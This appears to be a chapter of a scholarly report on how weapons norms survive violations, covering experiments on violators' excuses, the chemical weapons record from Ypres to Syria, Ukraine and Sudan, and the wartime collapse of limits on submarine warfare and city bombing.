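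The idea of norm death is controversial. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, call claims of norm death "empirically incorrect and theoretically misleading". Absolute norms are a particularly hard case because they allow no exceptions. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, notes that scholars have expected violations to weaken the torture prohibition for this reason. A weapons taboo has the same difficulty, because anyone who accepts one exception has already started to judge the weapon's use case by case.

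The argument that follows a violation may change the violator as well as the norm, according to research on deviance, the sociologists' term for conduct that breaks a norm and meets disapproval. Harald Müller and Wolfgang Kötter found that scandals over nuclear supplies led West Germany, which had been lax about exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, to champion strict controls. States can also stop challenging a norm's validity. India once denounced the groups that control nuclear exports as cartels but later tried to join them.

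Governments may also argue about which of two norms matters more. After Syria's chemical attacks, American officials could have invoked the responsibility to protect, but Orchard and Wiener show that under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump they put the ban on chemical weapons first. A violator can instead claim that national survival outranks a weapons ban. This disputes the ban's application if the claim is limited to one emergency, but its validity if the priority is meant to be permanent.

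### Which replies reduce support for punishment

These studies follow norms over decades, whereas Morse and Pratt measured the immediate effect of a violator's words on people's willingness to punish it. In September 2024 they surveyed about 2,800 Americans, selected to match the census on basic characteristics. Each read two scenarios set five years in the future. In one, an unnamed country's troops may have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government had reportedly imprisoned opposition members without charge, and dozens had died.

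The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies, chosen at random. In the denial for the invasion scenario, the government blamed separatists in the neighbouring country. In the challenge to application, it admitted the attack but called it an emergency defence against countries that harbour terrorists. In the challenge to validity, it admitted the attack and said that traditional limits on military force were obsolete. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a UN expert body. Afterwards, respondents rated how certain they were that the government was responsible, how outraged they were, and how much they supported each of four responses: a public demand to stop, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, economic penalties and material help for the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the ratings of the four responses into one index of support for punishment.

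The table compares each reply with declining to comment, averaged over both scenarios.

| Reply | Certainty | Outrage | Support for punishment | After a UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Down about 0.3 on a five-point scale | No clear change | Down 0.16 | Reduction cancelled |
| Challenge to application | No clear change | Down | Down 0.28 | Up 0.10, but still below the no-comment level |
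| Challenge to validity | Up | No clear change | No clear fall | No clear change |

The 0.16 is a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, so none of these effects is very large. But merely pleading an exception had an effect about 50% larger than the country's record of obeying or breaking international law, and more than three times as large as whether it was a democracy. The estimate for the challenge to validity was also negative, with a p-value of 0.08, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit to the violator.

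Support for punishment recovered completely when the UN rebutted the denial with physical evidence and eyewitness accounts. The UN also rebutted the claimed exception, calling the invasion a flagrant violation that fears of terrorism could not justify, but this reversed only about a third of the excuse's effect. Morse and Pratt suggest that Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on morals, or that people in general are easier to persuade about facts. Reminding respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias made no significant difference.

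They repeated the experiment with 285 foreign policy officials recruited through LinkedIn. Only 2% of the people they contacted took part, and 56% of the final sample were American, so the sample represents the world's diplomats poorly. The overall pattern was similar, although the effect of denials was less certain (p = 0.07). Officials from richer Western countries responded strongly to claimed exceptions (a fall of 0.64) but not to denials, while officials from the Global South did the opposite. The sample was too small to establish that the two groups really differed.

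An open defence may help a government more at home. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) asked 2,529 Americans to judge a future American government that had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. In the chemical weapons case, the government had failed to destroy a stockpile. Apologising, blaming a subordinate and attacking the treaty or its experts each won it more support than silence. Attacks made people expect more violations in future, but also raised, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, their belief that the government looked after its citizens. The effects were much the same for all three treaties. A leader who publicly rejects a weapons ban may be seeking votes rather than trying to persuade foreign governments.

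### Short-term punishment and long-term acceptance

Together, the two lines of research imply that challenging a norm's application protects violators most reliably, whereas challenging its validity gains them little abroad. Yet Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider the first kind of challenge normal and often healthy for a norm, and the second dangerous.

The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* proposes judging a norm's strength by beliefs, rhetorical support and actions together. Morse and Pratt recorded reactions to a single accusation within minutes, and none of their three main outcomes shows whether respondents still accepted the rule. A person can firmly believe in the ban on aggression and still think that a particular invader had a reason to attack.

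But punishment and acceptance affect each other over time, because excuses that regularly lower C make the next violation more tempting. When other states reject an excuse, as they rejected Kouchner's proposal, the norm becomes clearer, and when they accept one, the norm becomes narrower but may still be firm. The worst outcome is probably an excuse that nobody accepts or refutes, because every later violator can reuse it. The condition that disputes must not become permanent is meant to cover this case, but Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's 2013 paper gives no number of years or disputes after which they count as permanent. Morse and Pratt also leave open whether, in the long term, exceptions make international law more flexible and durable or multiply until the original rule is unrecognisable.

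### Replies to an accusation of autonomous targeting

If a drone destroyed a column of trucks and witnesses said that no person had chosen the target, the accused government could deny that the drone was its own or claim that an operator had approved the strike. Wreckage and witnesses might disprove the first claim but would rarely disprove the second, because the drone would look the same either way and the government would hold the software and mission records. The UN might therefore be unable to issue the kind of rebuttal that cancelled the effect of denials in the experiment.

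A government making a challenge to application would accept that people should control the use of force and argue that they did. It might say that a commander chose the road, the hour and the type of vehicle, or that the drone switched to autonomous mode only after the enemy jammed its radio link. It might add that the weapon could attack only military equipment. Any of these replies would give some support to a norm of human control. But if other governments accepted the first reply, human control would require no more than choosing a time, a place and a kind of target.

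The government could attack the norm itself by saying that human approval is obsolete because people react too slowly, or that software makes fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. It could also say that no such rule exists, which would be a radical claim about an established weapons ban but much easier to defend here. The penalty would probably be small, since Morse and Pratt expect violations of emerging norms to provoke less damaging backlash than violations of settled law.

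## Chemical weapons: what detection and punishment achieved

Governments have broken the ban on poison gas repeatedly since 1915, and since the 1980s international investigators have examined many of the breaches in detail. That makes gas the best available test of whether violators stop once identified, and of what happens when identification brings little response.

### Gas from 1915 to 1945

In 1899, Germany and other governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. When German troops released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, German officials argued that the agreement did not apply because no projectile had carried the gas. Britain responded with its own gas attacks within five months, and by 1918 all the main armies on the Western Front were using gas. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people during the war.

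The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but not its manufacture or storage. It created no inspection body and set no penalties. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so for them it amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

Shells and bullets have killed far more people than gas, so it isn't obvious why gas should have a taboo of its own. Price, whose book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* traces the history of the ban, does not think that gas is necessarily a more horrible way to die. Price attributes the 1925 ban partly to the fear of gas attacks on cities from the air, which made gas something like the first weapon of mass destruction. Price also thinks the taboo has done harm by helping to make other weapons seem "conventional" and therefore acceptable. For decades, governments tried to avoid gas in wars between industrialised countries but quietly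 tolerated it elsewhere.

When Italian forces began using mustard gas in Ethiopia in December 1935, for example, both countries had joined the Protocol, so Italy broke a treaty as well as a norm. The Italian government either denied the attacks or called them reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities, and it did not officially admit them until 1996. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it left out oil, added no sanctions for the gas attacks, and lifted the existing ones in July 1936. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. In the decision rule, q was zero and C was small.

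Japan, which had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, used gas against Chinese troops who could not retaliate in kind. In Europe, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War and neither used them on the battlefield, though the Nazi government murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Fear of retaliation explains most of the difference between how armies treated enemies with and without gas.

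General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against Japan is a better test of the norm itself, because Japan could barely have retaliated by then. In late May, during the bloody battle for Okinawa, Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that American troops use gas on isolated pockets of Japanese resistance. He argued that gas was no less humane than the phosphorus and flamethrowers the troops were already using. An attack would have broken the norm and President Roosevelt's public pledge not to use gas first, but it would not have broken any treaty binding the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol.

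*Unthinkable and Tragic*, a study of the psychology of weapons taboos, analyses Marshall's proposal to use gas. According to psychologists, people usually refuse even to consider trading a sacred value for money or convenience, but they will consider trading it, painfully, for another sacred value. Marshall was weighing the ban on gas against the lives of American soldiers. A full taboo would have kept him from raising the idea, yet he evidently felt that gas needed a justification that flamethrowers did not. The war ended within three months and American forces never used gas, so nobody can know whether they would have used it in an invasion of Japan.

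### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, so it broke a treaty when it began attacking Iranian troops with chemical weapons in 1983. Detection was fairly quick. The UN Secretary-General sent specialists to Iran in March 1984, and they confirmed that chemical weapons had caused the injuries they saw. The president of the Security Council condemned the attacks that month without naming Iraq, and a Council president first named it two years later. The Council never imposed sanctions for the attacks. The US government condemned Iraq publicly, but it also feared an Iranian victory and gave Iraq intelligence about Iranian forces.

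The attacks continued for five years. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people by most estimates. That July the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged that his country had used chemical weapons and said that Iran had used them first.

In 1988, this record supported the erosion hypothesis. Everyone knew Iraq was the attacker, almost nobody punished it, and it had gone from attacking soldiers to attacking a town full of civilians. Over the next decade, though, governments agreed to their strongest weapons ban yet, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It prohibits making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, requires members to destroy their stocks, and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons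 (OPCW). Price regards the treaty as a response to Iraq's attacks, and points out that twenty-five years passed before the next large-scale chemical attack.

The treaty that followed Iraq's chemical attacks is the best evidence in the chemical record that a violation can leave a norm stronger. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that outcry is what strengthens norms, because the outcry over the attacks had been weak. But the attacks were not the treaty's only cause. Diplomats had begun preparing it before Iraq's first attacks, and the end of the Cold War made the two largest owners of chemical weapons willing to give them up.

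### Ghouta and Syria's accession

The Arms Control Association's *Responses to Violations of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons* (2019) reports that Syrian government forces started using chemical weapons in late 2012 and that the attack on Ghouta in August 2013 killed more than 1,400 people. UN inspectors were already in Damascus investigating earlier incidents, and within four weeks they confirmed that the Ghouta attackers had used sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to identify the attackers. The United States, Britain and France blamed Bashar al-Assad's government, which blamed the rebels.

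President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and the United States now threatened air strikes. The threat was shaky, since the British parliament had voted against taking part and Congress was reluctant. Even so, it led Russia to negotiate a plan with the United States, and Assad accepted it. Syria joined the Convention and declared its arsenal, and an international operation removed or destroyed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan's timetable and raised the possibility of coercive measures if Syria did not comply.

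A few months after Ghouta, Price contrasted this response with the one Iraq had received. Price predicted that even if Syria escaped military punishment, there would be no "stampede of would-be violators". Price thought the Bush administration had done more damage to the taboo on torture than Syria had done to the taboo on chemical weapons, because many more governments were likely to follow the administration's example.

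### How investigators counted and attributed later attacks

Syria soon resumed chemical attacks, mostly with chlorine. Chlorine has so many civilian uses that the Convention bans it only as a weapon, so Syria could hand over its declared stockpile and still have chlorine to attack with. Syria had by then joined the Convention, and the Arms Control Association describes its attacks as the first documented use of chemical weapons by any member state.

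Counts of chemical attacks in Syria vary with the standard of proof. By June 2018, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had investigated more than 80 allegations and confirmed chemical use in 16 cases. A UN human rights commission had documented 38 attacks by September 2018 and held the government responsible for most of them. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, used a looser standard and counted 336 attacks up to early 2019, attributing about 98% to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group.

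The Fact-Finding Mission could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body with the OPCW, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was responsible. Its investigators interviewed witnesses, studied impact sites and matched attacks to flights, in some cases identifying the air base and the squadron. For the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, they also compared samples with the stock that Syria had surrendered. In two years they attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State.

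In late 2017, after the finding on Khan Shaykhun, Russia ended the investigation by vetoing the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate in the Security Council. Russia complained that the investigators had been unprofessional, but the Arms Control Association believes Russia objected to their conclusions about its ally.

The veto did not work for long, because no member of the OPCW has one. In June 2018 the members voted, 82 to 24, to let the organisation attribute attacks itself. Its new Investigation and Identification Team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one on Douma in April 2018, though it did not publish that finding until January 2023. The unpunished violations had led other governments to strengthen the means of detection, as the reinforcement hypothesis predicts. But the Douma finding took almost five years, and the Syrian army had captured the town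 within days of the attack.

### What the air strikes and the suspension changed

The United States bombed a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and a year later it joined Britain and France in striking several sites after the one on Douma. If punishment deters, chemical attacks should have declined after each set of strikes.

Detection and punishment had some effect. Investigators attributed no sarin attack to the Syrian government between the 2013 agreement and March 2017, and none after the American strike that April. Chlorine attacks continued throughout, and a UN commission identified four uses of chemical weapons between January and July 2018. Assad may have concluded that foreign governments would respond with force to sarin, or to mass deaths shown on television, but not to small chlorine attacks. By the Berlin group's count, an attack had well under a 1% chance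 of bringing air strikes.

After the strikes of April 2018, reports of chemical attacks became rare. The US government alleged one more, in May 2019. Deterrence could account for the decline, but so could the course of the war. By the summer of 2018 the Syrian government had recaptured most of the rebel enclaves where it had been using chlorine, so it had much less to gain from further attacks.

Diplomatic punishment was slower still. In April 2021 the members of the OPCW voted, 87 to 15, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Neither Syria nor the other members lost much by it. A government that had survived ten years of civil war, sanctions and two rounds of air strikes was unlikely to change course to regain these rights.

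### Syria since Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. In February 2025 the OPCW's director-general took a nine-point plan to Damascus. UN Geneva's *Chemical weapons watchdog hits reset button* (2025) lists a better international reputation among the rewards for compliance.

The visits that followed found weapons that earlier inspections had missed. In 2013 Syria had declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at places not on that list. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that they included rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack. The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, but while Assad ruled it could not prove that he was hiding weapons.

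Not everyone accepted the new evidence. According to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Russia's delegate argued that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and was assigning blame without proper investigation. China's delegate wanted the subject closed. Even Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, quotes Katoub as saying that Israeli air strikes and the wider regional war had complicated the search. The OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

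The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. In November its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that her teams had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Two days later the state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

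This is good news for disarmament but only modest evidence about the norm's strength. The new leaders have strong reasons to expose the crimes of the government they overthrew, and the weapons were never theirs. It does suggest that a government seeking acceptance abroad still thinks giving up chemical weapons will help.

### Nerve agents as murder weapons

While the argument over Syria continued, other governments were using nerve agents to kill individuals. In February 2017 assassins killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. The United States and others blamed North Korea, which has never joined the Convention. In March 2018 two Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded poison. Russia,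 a member of the Convention, denied involvement.

The Salisbury attack drew one of the broadest diplomatic responses to any chemical violation. More than 20 governments expelled a total of about 150 Russian diplomats. In 2019 the members of the Convention added the Novichok family of nerve agents to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals, the first time they had changed the list. Less than a year later, in August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent from the same family. Western governments blamed the Russian state, which again denied responsibility.

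The law became stricter, but if Western governments are right, the violator did it again. The expulsions were unusually broad, but a government that considers an exile or critic dangerous enough to murder may accept losing some embassy staff.

### Ukraine

Russia's use of chemical agents in Ukraine consists mostly of tear gas. Police forces may use tear gas, but the Convention bans it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers can't immediately tell which gas they face and might respond with something worse. In May 2024 the US State Department determined that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent. It thought Russia was probably trying to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. OPCW inspectors confirmed tear gas from a battle site that November, as Arms Control Today's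 *OPCW Finds Toxic Chemical Use in Ukraine* (2024) reported.

*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026) put the number of cases at more than 12,500 by March 2026. Korczynski, a German diplomat at the OPCW, argued that use on this scale needed logistics, written instructions and official backing. The news agency УНН (2026) reported that Ukraine's tally had passed 14,000 by November. These figures come mainly from Ukraine, the victim. Inspectors had confirmed tear gas in only three reports by the time Korczynski spoke, and the evidence for chloropicrin came from intelligence agencies. But even if most of the allegations were wrong, the remaining cases would outnumber the attacks in Syria, though those in Ukraine have been far less deadly.

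Attribution has lagged behind detection. The OPCW's reports identified the gas but did not officially name who had used it, and Korczynski was still asking the OPCW to do so. Ukraine therefore conducted its own investigation with the OPCW's help, and in November 2026 it blamed Russian troops for an attack in 2024. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reported that 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026), Russia's envoy replied that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that Russia had also questioned who handled the samples for an earlier OPCW report and had accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself.

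Russia has faced some consequences for this, but reported cases have kept accumulating. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council in 2023, and Western governments have imposed sanctions on its chemical defence troops. In December 2024 Ukrainian agents killed the general who commanded those troops, a day after Ukraine charged him with ordering the use of banned chemicals.

### Sudan

Sudan is the newest and least certain case. In April 2025 the US government determined that Sudan, a member of the Convention, had used chemical weapons in 2024 during its civil war, but it published no evidence. In October 2025 the broadcaster France 24 identified two apparent chlorine attacks from September 2024, one on a military base and one on an oil refinery north of Khartoum, both in areas then held by the rebel Rapid Support Forces.

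More evidence appeared in September 2026, as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) recounts. The Washington Post examined documents that suggested a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026) notes that security officials from an unnamed Middle Eastern country supplied the documents, so the source may have had an interest in the war. Separately, a team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them independently described an incident at the refinery after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The team found the accounts credible and consistent, but could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

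Sudan denies the allegations. Its own committee reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence, and the foreign ministry says the United States ignored an invitation to send experts. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes the American ambassador's reply that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms" cannot replace independent verification. A challenge inspection, which any member of the Convention can request at short notice, is the obvious way to settle the matter. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called for one. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, perhaps because each fears being inspected next.

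The penalties on Sudan so far are American sanctions, imposed in June 2025 and July 2026, and possibly the loss of its seat on the OPCW council, which was considering the allegations against it. In March 2026 the United States threatened in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) to "revisit our approach" to that seat, and in November Sudan was not among the African members approved for the next term. Rwanda, which faced no such allegations, also lost its place, so the change may have been ordinary rotation.

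### Price's case and the case for erosion

The four measures of a norm's strength give different results for Iraq and for Syria before and after 2014.

| Measure | Iraq, 1983–88 | Syria, 2013 | Syria after 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Repeated attacks over five years | Smaller attacks, then more than 1,400 deaths at Ghouta | Dozens or hundreds of attacks, mostly with chlorine |
| What the violator said | Denials, then an admission that blamed Iran for starting | Denied it and blamed the rebels | Continued denials, with Russian support |
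| How third parties reacted | Mild statements and no UN sanctions | Threat of air strikes, unanimous Council resolution | Two rounds of air strikes, Russian veto, suspension in 2021 |
| Law and military doctrine | No new ban during the war, the Convention five years later | Syria joined the Convention and gave up its declared stock | OPCW gained the power to attribute, Syria hid weapons |

Price's case for reinforcement is strongest in the middle column, where Syria met a far stronger reaction than Iraq had and made a real concession. In the last column, what governments said and wrote into law still supports Price, but Syria's actions went unpunished, which supports the critics.

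The wider record since 2013 gives a similar result. More governments are using chemical weapons, as we would expect if the norm were eroding. Large attacks by states had all but disappeared in the twenty-five years before Ghouta, but since then Syria, North Korea, Russia and Sudan have been credibly accused of using chemical weapons. In October 2025, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of allegations. Mohanasakthivel (2025) sees a pattern in which states test the enforcement system and often face no significant consequences.

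If the norm were eroding, violators should also be getting bolder and treaties looser, but neither has happened. None of these four governments has claimed a right to use chemical weapons. No member has left the Convention over the attacks, and every change to its rules has made them stricter. Reactions are harder to compare because the attacks differed so much in scale. The Ghouta attack led to a threat of war and chemical weapons use in Sudan led to trade and travel restrictions, but Ghouta killed more than 1,400 people, while the refinery incident in Sudan apparently made about 20 ill.

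Price was right that there would be no rush to chemical weapons, but "reinforcement" overstates what followed. States still accept the norm, but compliance has slipped. Three of the Convention's 193 members face credible accusations, which is still some way from the constant non-compliance that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think destroys a norm.

### Was it the norm or the threat of force?

One objection to Price is that Syria joined the Convention because it feared American bombs, which is clearly true. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) attributes the decision to Russian and American pressure and the wish to avert air strikes. Assad's later conduct fits this explanation, since a leader who had come to accept the ban would not have hidden bombs and rockets from the inspectors or gone on using chlorine.

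The most plausible explanation is that the norm against chemical weapons led the United States to threaten Syria, and that the threat led Syria to give way. About 100,000 people had already died in the war, yet Price points out that no country had been considering intervention before the chemical attacks. The United States may have had a strategic motive, since Syria's arsenal also threatened its neighbours, but the arsenal had existed for decades without provoking a threat of this kind.

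This saves part of Price's argument, because reinforcing the norm does not require changing the violator's views. But if the norm worked by raising C, it worked only while someone was willing to punish violations. Once the Americans had their agreement and the crisis had passed, chlorine attacks again carried little penalty.

### Did the concern about gas excuse other killing?

Other critics argued that governments were defending the wrong norm. The political scientist John Mueller doubted that chemical weapons were worse than assault rifles. Betcy Jose called it "wrongheaded" to examine civilian deaths through the ban on chemical weapons, when the Ghouta victims were a small fraction of the civilians killed. Charli Carpenter asked why the international community was defending this norm rather than the broader norm of protecting civilians.

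Price replied that the critics had assumed a trade-off without demonstrating it. Their argument works only if governments would have done more about the shelling and starvation of civilians had they cared less about gas, and Price saw no evidence of that. Horror at gas had at least made governments act. Price also thought that a successful limit on one weapon could become a precedent for limiting others.

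The reply is persuasive about the period before Ghouta, when governments were doing very little for Syrian civilians anyway, but less so about what came next. The plan to remove the arsenal needed Assad's cooperation for months, which gave foreign governments a reason to deal with him. By ending the threat of air strikes, it may also have convinced him that he could use any other weapon safely. At least 500,000 people had died in the war by 2019. That doesn't prove that the chemical agreement increased the death toll, because nobody knows whether air strikes in 2013 would have shortened the war or made it worse. But the objection is about more than public attention, because a government that draws a red line at one weapon also signals to its opponents which weapons it will tolerate.

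### Identification without punishment

Investigators have become much better at identifying chemical attackers since 1984, but identification alone has rarely stopped the attackers, as the decision rule predicts when C is small. Iraq kept using chemical weapons after UN specialists confirmed its attacks. Syria did the same after the Joint Investigative Mechanism traced attacks to particular squadrons, as did Russia, by most Western accounts, after the Salisbury poisoning.

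This evidence is biased because it includes only the failures of deterrence. Attacks that governments decided against for fear of exposure leave nothing to investigate. The four accused governments were also already isolated, or powerful enough to tolerate isolation. Exposure may well restrain states with more to lose, which would help explain why most of the Convention's members have never faced a serious accusation.

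Delay weakens deterrence too. A chemical attack can help an army take a town within days, but the official finding may come years later. Punishment had its clearest effect in Syria, where threats or strikes came within weeks and the government then avoided sarin for a time. However, it continued chemical attacks by switching to a weapon whose use other governments were prepared to overlook.

It is harder to establish whether the unpunished attacks in Syria encouraged attacks elsewhere. In Sudan, as in Syria, the government has been accused of using chlorine on opponents who could not retaliate in kind. But no public evidence shows that Sudanese commanders were following Assad's example, and they could have thought of using chlorine themselves. Attackers also faced no threat of such retaliation in earlier cases, from Ethiopia and China to Halabja and Ghouta.

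Detection may now become harder too. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and warns that the decision puts critical work at risk. If that work suffers, p will fall while C is already low.

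## Why nuclear non-use has held while limits on submarines and city bombing collapsed

Governments have used poison gas many times since 1945, but none has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August of that year. The usual explanations are that nuclear-armed states fear retaliation, the weapons have little military use, and a taboo protects a clear line between nuclear weapons and all others. Two restraints from between the world wars help distinguish between these explanations. Governments agreed not to sink merchant ships without warning and tried to agree not to bomb civilians, but both limits collapsed during the Second World War.

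### Submarines: a clear rule that collapsed first

In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, which helped bring the United States into the war. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 therefore required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until its passengers, crew and papers were in a place of safety, and lifeboats on the open sea did not normally count as one. The only exception was a ship that persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. When most of the treaty expired in 1936, a separate protocol kept this rule in force. Germany joined within weeks, and nearly 50 states had joined by 1939.

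Few limits on warfare have been as precise or as widely accepted as the rule that submarines must get a merchant ship's people to safety before sinking it, but the rule made submarines almost useless against trade. Submarines survive by hiding, and to obey the rule they had to surface, stop the ship and find somewhere safe for people they had no room to carry. A single gun on the merchant ship could sink a surfaced submarine, and Britain increased the danger by arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio.

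Germany initially ordered its submarine commanders to follow the rule. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, one of them torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 110 people, apparently because he mistook it for an armed cruiser. The German government denied responsibility and accused Britain of sinking the ship. Over the next few months it loosened its orders step by step, and in August 1940 it declared a zone around the British Isles where submarines could sink almost any ship on sight.

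Britain kept to the rule for longer, but in May 1940 it announced that it would sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, even though the 1930 rule bound the United States and President Roosevelt had denounced German submarine attacks as piracy three months earlier. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost in the war.

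After the war, the international tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. His lawyer obtained a written statement from the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The tribunal did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that sinking neutral ships without warning had broken the rule. It did not base his sentence on these breaches, citing the British order for the Skagerrak and Nimitz's evidence, and he served ten years for other crimes.

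The judges thus upheld the rule but imposed no penalty for breaking it. In the decision rule introduced earlier, C had fallen almost to zero because the governments that would normally have condemned Germany had done the same.

### City bombing: how each side cited the other's breaches

The limits on bombing were weaker from the start. A 1907 treaty prohibited attacks on undefended towns, but governments could argue that a city with soldiers or anti-aircraft guns was defended. In 1923 a commission of lawyers at The Hague drafted rules that would have banned bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets, but no government ratified them.

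On 1 September 1939, Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians in unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns on the day of the appeal, and later in the month they bombed Warsaw heavily. Germany justified the attack by saying that Warsaw was a defended city.

In western Europe, the limit on city bombing broke down through a series of reprisals, some of them for acts that were accidental or invented. On 10 May 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. German propagandists blamed the Allies and threatened retaliation. Four days later the German air force destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet allowed bombers to attack industry east of the Rhine.

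On 24 August, German aircraft bombed central London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, Hitler promised to erase British cities, and the mass bombing of London began on 7 September. Germany presented its November raid on Coventry as a reprisal for a British raid on Munich. Britain then bombed the centre of Mannheim in reprisal for Coventry.

Reciprocity can protect a limit only if each side can tell whether the other has broken it. Bombers in 1940 were so inaccurate that the victims could not distinguish a failed attack on a factory from a deliberate attack on houses. The attackers often couldn't hit a factory even when they tried. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

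British commanders responded by choosing targets their crews could find. A directive in February 1942 focused their attacks on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers. Allied bombing killed more than 30,000 people in Hamburg in July 1943 and about 25,000 in Dresden in February 1945. In March 1945, American aircraft burned much of Tokyo in a single night. *Most humane of all weapons* (2023) puts the death toll at over 100,000.

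British ministers nevertheless kept telling Parliament that their bombers were aiming at military targets. By denying that they were attacking civilians, they conceded that such attacks were wrong, but this did not protect anyone from the bombing.

### Legro's finding about military organisations

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the limits on submarines, bombing and gas in his book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and a 1997 article. He judged the strength of each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. By these standards, the rule on submarines should have survived best and the limits on bombing worst, with gas in between. But the submarine rule collapsed first, while restraint over gas lasted throughout the Second World War in Europe.

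The culture of each armed service, meaning its beliefs about how to win wars, predicted the outcomes better. The German navy regarded submarines as its main weapon against British trade and soon pressed for fewer restrictions. Britain's Royal Navy was organised around battleships, expected little from submarines, and kept to the restrictions for longer. The Royal Air Force had believed since the 1920s that bombing an enemy's industry and morale could win a war, whereas the Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to fight alongside the army. Few generals on either side wanted gas, which would have slowed their own troops.

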